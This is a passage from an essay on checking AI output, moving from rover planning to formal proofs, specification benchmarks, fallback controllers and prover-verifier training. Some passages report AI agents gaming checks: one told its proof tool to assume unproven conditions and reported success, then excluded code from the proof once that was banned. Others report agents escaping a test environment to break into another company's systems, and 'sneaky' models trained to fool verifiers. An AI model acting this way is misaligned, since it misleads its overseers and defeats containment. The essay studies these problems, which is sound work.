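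The case does not support requiring human understanding either. A long drive across open ground is about as easy to understand as a rover plan can be, and experts planned it. Squyres says there was "something different about this dune". Preventing the accident required a decision to have the rover check its own progress, rather than a better understanding of the plan.

### A swapped field in a proven program

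A cleaner example comes from software. In Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, AI agents wrote security programs and a proof tool checked them. One program implemented SSH, a standard for secure connections between computers. Both computers create their encryption keys by combining four values in a fixed order: a shared secret (K), a summary of the opening exchange (H), a letter for the key's purpose (X) and a session identifier. The agent swapped the middle two:

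| | Order of the values |
|---|---|
| The standard | K, H, X, session identifier |
| The agent's program | K, X, H, session identifier |

The tool proved all 1,190 conditions it had generated for the program. These ruled out faults such as reading outside the available memory, but nobody had specified the order of the values. When the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening exchange appeared to work because it did not depend on the new keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's program might have exchanged messages without trouble, because both would have created the same wrong keys.

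A reviewer who knew the standard could have found the swap in the program's 3,800 lines, but testing against OpenSSH exposed it first. The case therefore supports having a second check that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, whether or not a person does it. Human review did catch another fault in the same project. When the agent could not prove some conditions for a different program, it set the tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead.

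### Why a checked theorem is different

Krentsel and colleagues accept that a specification can be complete if the problem is narrow enough. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, one formula gives the correct output for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. A proof can establish whether the circuit matches that formula, but not whether it will overheat.

Mathematics can offer the same completeness for much harder problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported the next day that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof, but almost nobody had understood it yet. People can still accept the theorem once they know that its formal statement is right. A mathematician has to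 confirm that the statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of OpenAI's proofs. This job is limited because mathematicians had stated the conjecture and studied its meaning long before the proof existed. The certificate matters more than the proof's coming from a capable model. *OpenAI Math* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some results without a formal version "could have issues". A rover team, by contrast, writes part of its specification anew for every plan, under time pressure, and may discover what it left out only after seeing the plan or carrying it out.

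### Reading the specification instead of the plan

If proofs are reliable and specifications are not, people could spend their time on the specifications. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, makes this the basis of a research programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. As AI systems produce more proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to understand both. The programme is funding tools that search for unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

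Its plans have become less sweeping since Dalrymple launched it in 2024. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to its verification tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

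Reading only the specification can save a lot of work. Philipp supervised the agents for about six hours on one encryption program, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. This is only one comparison, but it shows why people would want to leave the code to the proof tool.

But specifications can contain mistakes too. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write verified software, found 38 defects in the specifications of 9 of its 43 released projects. AI agents helped to find them. Claude identified 33 and Codex 30, including 25 that both found. Separately, *Vero* found groups of specifications that no program could satisfy together, which planners would call conflict sets. In one pair, one rule required the program to reject the character "=" and the other required the program to accept it.

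Software can find a contradiction by examining the specification alone. An omission is harder to find that way because, as Krentsel and colleagues note, people often find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state the general rule behind it. Operators might notice that the specification lacks a preference for finishing early only when they see a sample plan like Plan B. They would therefore need to understand some plans, though not every one.

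### Approving limits and a way back

People can also approve limits and leave the steps to the software, as they do with Perseverance's daily schedule. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version of this approach that pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier only has to confirm, a couple of steps ahead, that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the next steps would make that impossible, the cautious controller takes over, so the verifier does not have to prove that the advanced controller will always act safely.

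Opportunity's slip check worked in much the same way. Stopping after five metres of wheel movement limited how deep the rover could dig before people could respond, so the team did not have to predict which ripple would trap it. Maxwell acknowledged that the checks slowed the rover down. That delay would have been small compared with five weeks in a dune.

This approach works well where stopping is safe and people know which states the system can recover from. A rover can usually wait for instructions, but a car on a motorway needs a backup that can stop it safely. An agent can't take back an email that someone has read. The reply to the critics concedes that such guarantees suit power grids and supply chains better than they suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do.

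Approving a limit is safe only if someone has tested whether the system can get around it. Krentsel and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluators had assumed that the environment was isolated.

### Training models to be easier to check

The remaining option is to make the output itself easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with solutions to school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a larger model, the prover, to write solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In the "sneaky"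 role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers repeated the training so that the verifier became harder to fool.

People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training progressed, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although nobody had trained the model on their judgements. However, the more legible model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the answers right. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same training made mistakes more convincing. The method also needs problems with known answers, and a rover team has no answer key for preferences that nobody has written down. Training a planner this way could therefore make its plans more persuasive without making the missing preferences easier to notice.

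More recent proposals put more weight on output that programs can check. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple suggests that AI companies train models to write code with machine-checked proofs, because a proof has to cover every case and is harder to cheat than a set of tests. Such training would reward proofs that a program accepts, whether or not people can read them, and AI proofs can be hard to read. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the paper with the AI proof was impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper.
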